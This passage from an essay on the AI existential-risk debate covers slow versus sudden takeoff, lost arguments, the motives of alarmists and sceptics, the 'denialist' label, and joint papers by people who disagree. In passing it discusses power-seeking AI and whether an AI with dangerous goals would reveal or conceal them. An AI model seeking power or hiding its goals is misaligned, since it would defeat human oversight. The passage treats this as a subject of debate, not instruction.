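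It is also reasonable to change an argument when a premise starts to look doubtful, provided that the conclusion changes too. Adamczewski notes that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the harm they described would count as an existential risk, as one would expect after they had given up a premise. An advocate who gives up the jump but remains just as certain of disaster has to explain why. One commenter on Adamczewski's post tried to do this. He was confident that a transition lasting 200 years would be slow enough to be safe, but less confident the shorter it was. He imagined decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political argument, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up. Disaster could then happen without a jump if people kept failing to fix a problem they could see.

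### How the debate loses its place

The same post shows how easily an argument gets lost. Adamczewski wrote it in February 2019 and later published it with what he called significant flaws, because he was starting a new job and did not expect to have time to revise it. A reader guessed that people had already discussed the draft at length in a private document. He found this discouraging because any comment he made might repeat something the author had heard and rejected, and he had no way to check. Someone in his position can stay silent or risk repeating an objection, and is not at fault if the reply to it was never published.

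Much of the published debate has also been hard to find. Garfinkel found written arguments for a sudden jump only in a 2008 blog exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, and in a few paragraphs scattered through white papers. That is slowly changing. *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024) restated two of the main arguments, including the one about power-seeking, in a philosophy journal. On the critics' side, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed three objections that are common in the press but had received little rigorous attention from academics: that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that the real danger is human failings, and that people would have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe.

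There is still no standard text. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their book to contain the whole core argument, but it disappointed even a sympathetic reader who had been "really excited" about it (*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). The online supplement is larger, but Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that they did not design it to be read from end to end. Readers look up their own question and submit it if they can't find it.

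This suits someone with a single question but is less useful to someone who has read the answer and disagrees with it. Yampolskiy's surveys have the same limitation, since they generally state an objection, reply to it and move on. The 2021 survey, for example, quotes LeCun's point about safeguards but does not answer it or mention whether anybody else has. If the compilers also recorded what critics said next, readers could see which objections had developed and where critics or advocates were merely repeating themselves.

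### Who gains from alarm and from dismissal

Some people may not want the debate settled. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (Baum, 2018) distinguishes scepticism meant to improve understanding from scepticism expressed for some other purpose. Tobacco companies provided the model in the 1950s. They only had to persuade governments that the science was unsettled, not prove that cigarettes were safe. Baum thought AI companies might one day do the same, since regulation could cost them money too and the science of superintelligence really is unsettled.

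In 2018, however, he found only hints of this. In a survey he cites, only two of 45 projects to build AGI dismissed concerns about its risks. A more likely motive among academics was to protect their field. AI researchers had made grand promises before, and the British government's research council slashed its support for AI after a critical report by James Lighthill in 1973. Researchers who remember such episodes have reason to play down talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful. Yampolskiy's list includes their worry under the heading "Keep it Quiet".

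By 2025 a critic could argue that fear of AI attracts money. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls the warnings of AI executives "politics masked as predictions". On this view, a company that says it may be building humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation and present itself as the only guardian responsible enough to build it. Politicians then discuss hypothetical catastrophes instead of, for example, the software that dictates warehouse workers' movements. Wealthy donors pay for research on the danger, and young researchers choose the work that gets funded.

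Both accounts could be true of the same company, which may encourage warnings that make its product sound powerful and resist warnings that could lead to a ban. But O'Sullivan's account does not explain where the warnings came from. Wiener had no AI company to promote in 1960, and MIRI wants governments to stop the work that the companies' valuations depend on. O'Sullivan grants that the early theorists clarified questions about control and long-term risk that were useful later.

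Upton Sinclair remarked that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it, and Yampolskiy applies this to the AI industry. The remark also fits people who are paid to study the danger, as Yampolskiy recognises. He discloses that he would benefit if the field of AI safety flourished, and adds that, as a human being, he would also benefit from not being exterminated.

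Motives are a good reason to distrust unsupported claims. When an executive says that a secret model is terrifyingly powerful, it matters that the company is looking for investors. But motives are not a reason to reject Russell's coffee robot argument, because anyone can check the reasoning, regardless of who funds it.

### Whether to call critics denialists

Yampolskiy has written of "AI risk deniers" since 2015 and compares them to people who deny climate change. He defines denial as unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, but he reserves the word for those who deny any danger from existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable term for doubts about the danger of future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. By that standard, hardly any objections to the claim that AGI cannot be controlled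 are denial.

The word is fair when a company's own scientists warn of a danger and its publicists deny it, as happened with oil and the climate. Applied to an open question, it assumes a consensus that does not exist. Climate scientists can point to a century of measurements, while AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about consensus. He begins by citing the broad agreement among AI safety researchers, but when critics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he replies that "you don't get to vote on reality or truth".

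He calls someone who accepts the danger but doubts that safe AI is possible an "AI safety skeptic", which fairly describes Yampolskiy. He even lists "AI Can't be Safe" as an objection, and replies that not trying is the first step towards failure.

The other side has been no more polite. Yampolskiy collects dozens of insults that critics have used, including "AI weenies" and "fearmongers", and Newport calls Anthropic employees "far too weird" to be expected to act reasonably. Baum mentions that the AI researcher Oren Etzioni published an article that included a quotation comparing Bostrom to Donald Trump, but later apologised for it.

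Even mild labels can do harm. According to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, people who raise doubts in policy discussions apologise for sounding like sceptics and insist that they are not. If careful people keep their doubts to themselves, the remaining public objections will come from people who don't mind being labelled, and who may not have read the replies. Calling critics denialists could therefore increase the repetition it is meant to stop.

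### Writing down the disagreement

John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, and Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition by machine, disagreed about how sophisticated computers could become. In 1962 they wrote a paper together, *Sophistication in Computers: A Disagreement*, to find the point on which they really differed, rather than publishing an attack and a refutation as Wiener and Samuel had done two years earlier.

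When two people who disagree write a paper together, they cannot finish until each accepts the description of their own view, and a reply that misses an objection will not get past the person who made it. An exchange of articles lacks this check. Samuel could publish a slogan that Wiener had already argued against because he had no co-author to object to the draft.

LeCun and Bengio came close to this in a 2019 Facebook exchange, when LeCun suggested that perhaps they disagreed only about badly designed objectives that "somehow" could not be changed. They stopped there, but in a joint paper they would have had to replace "somehow" with an explanation of how an objective could become impossible to change, or a reason why that could not happen.

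The forecasters of 2023 also looked for their real disagreement, but they looked mainly for future events that would change their minds, and even one of the best of these would have done little to narrow the gap between them. Kelly and Selfridge's approach might be no better at producing agreement, but it leaves a record for people who were not there. Garfinkel and Yudkowsky, for instance, might try to agree on the wording of one sentence: "An AI system with dangerous goals will reveal them in failures that people can survive and learn from." Garfinkel would probably call it likely, and Yudkowsky would probably reject it. The next person to raise the objection could then start from their recorded reasons instead of the paperclip thought experiment.
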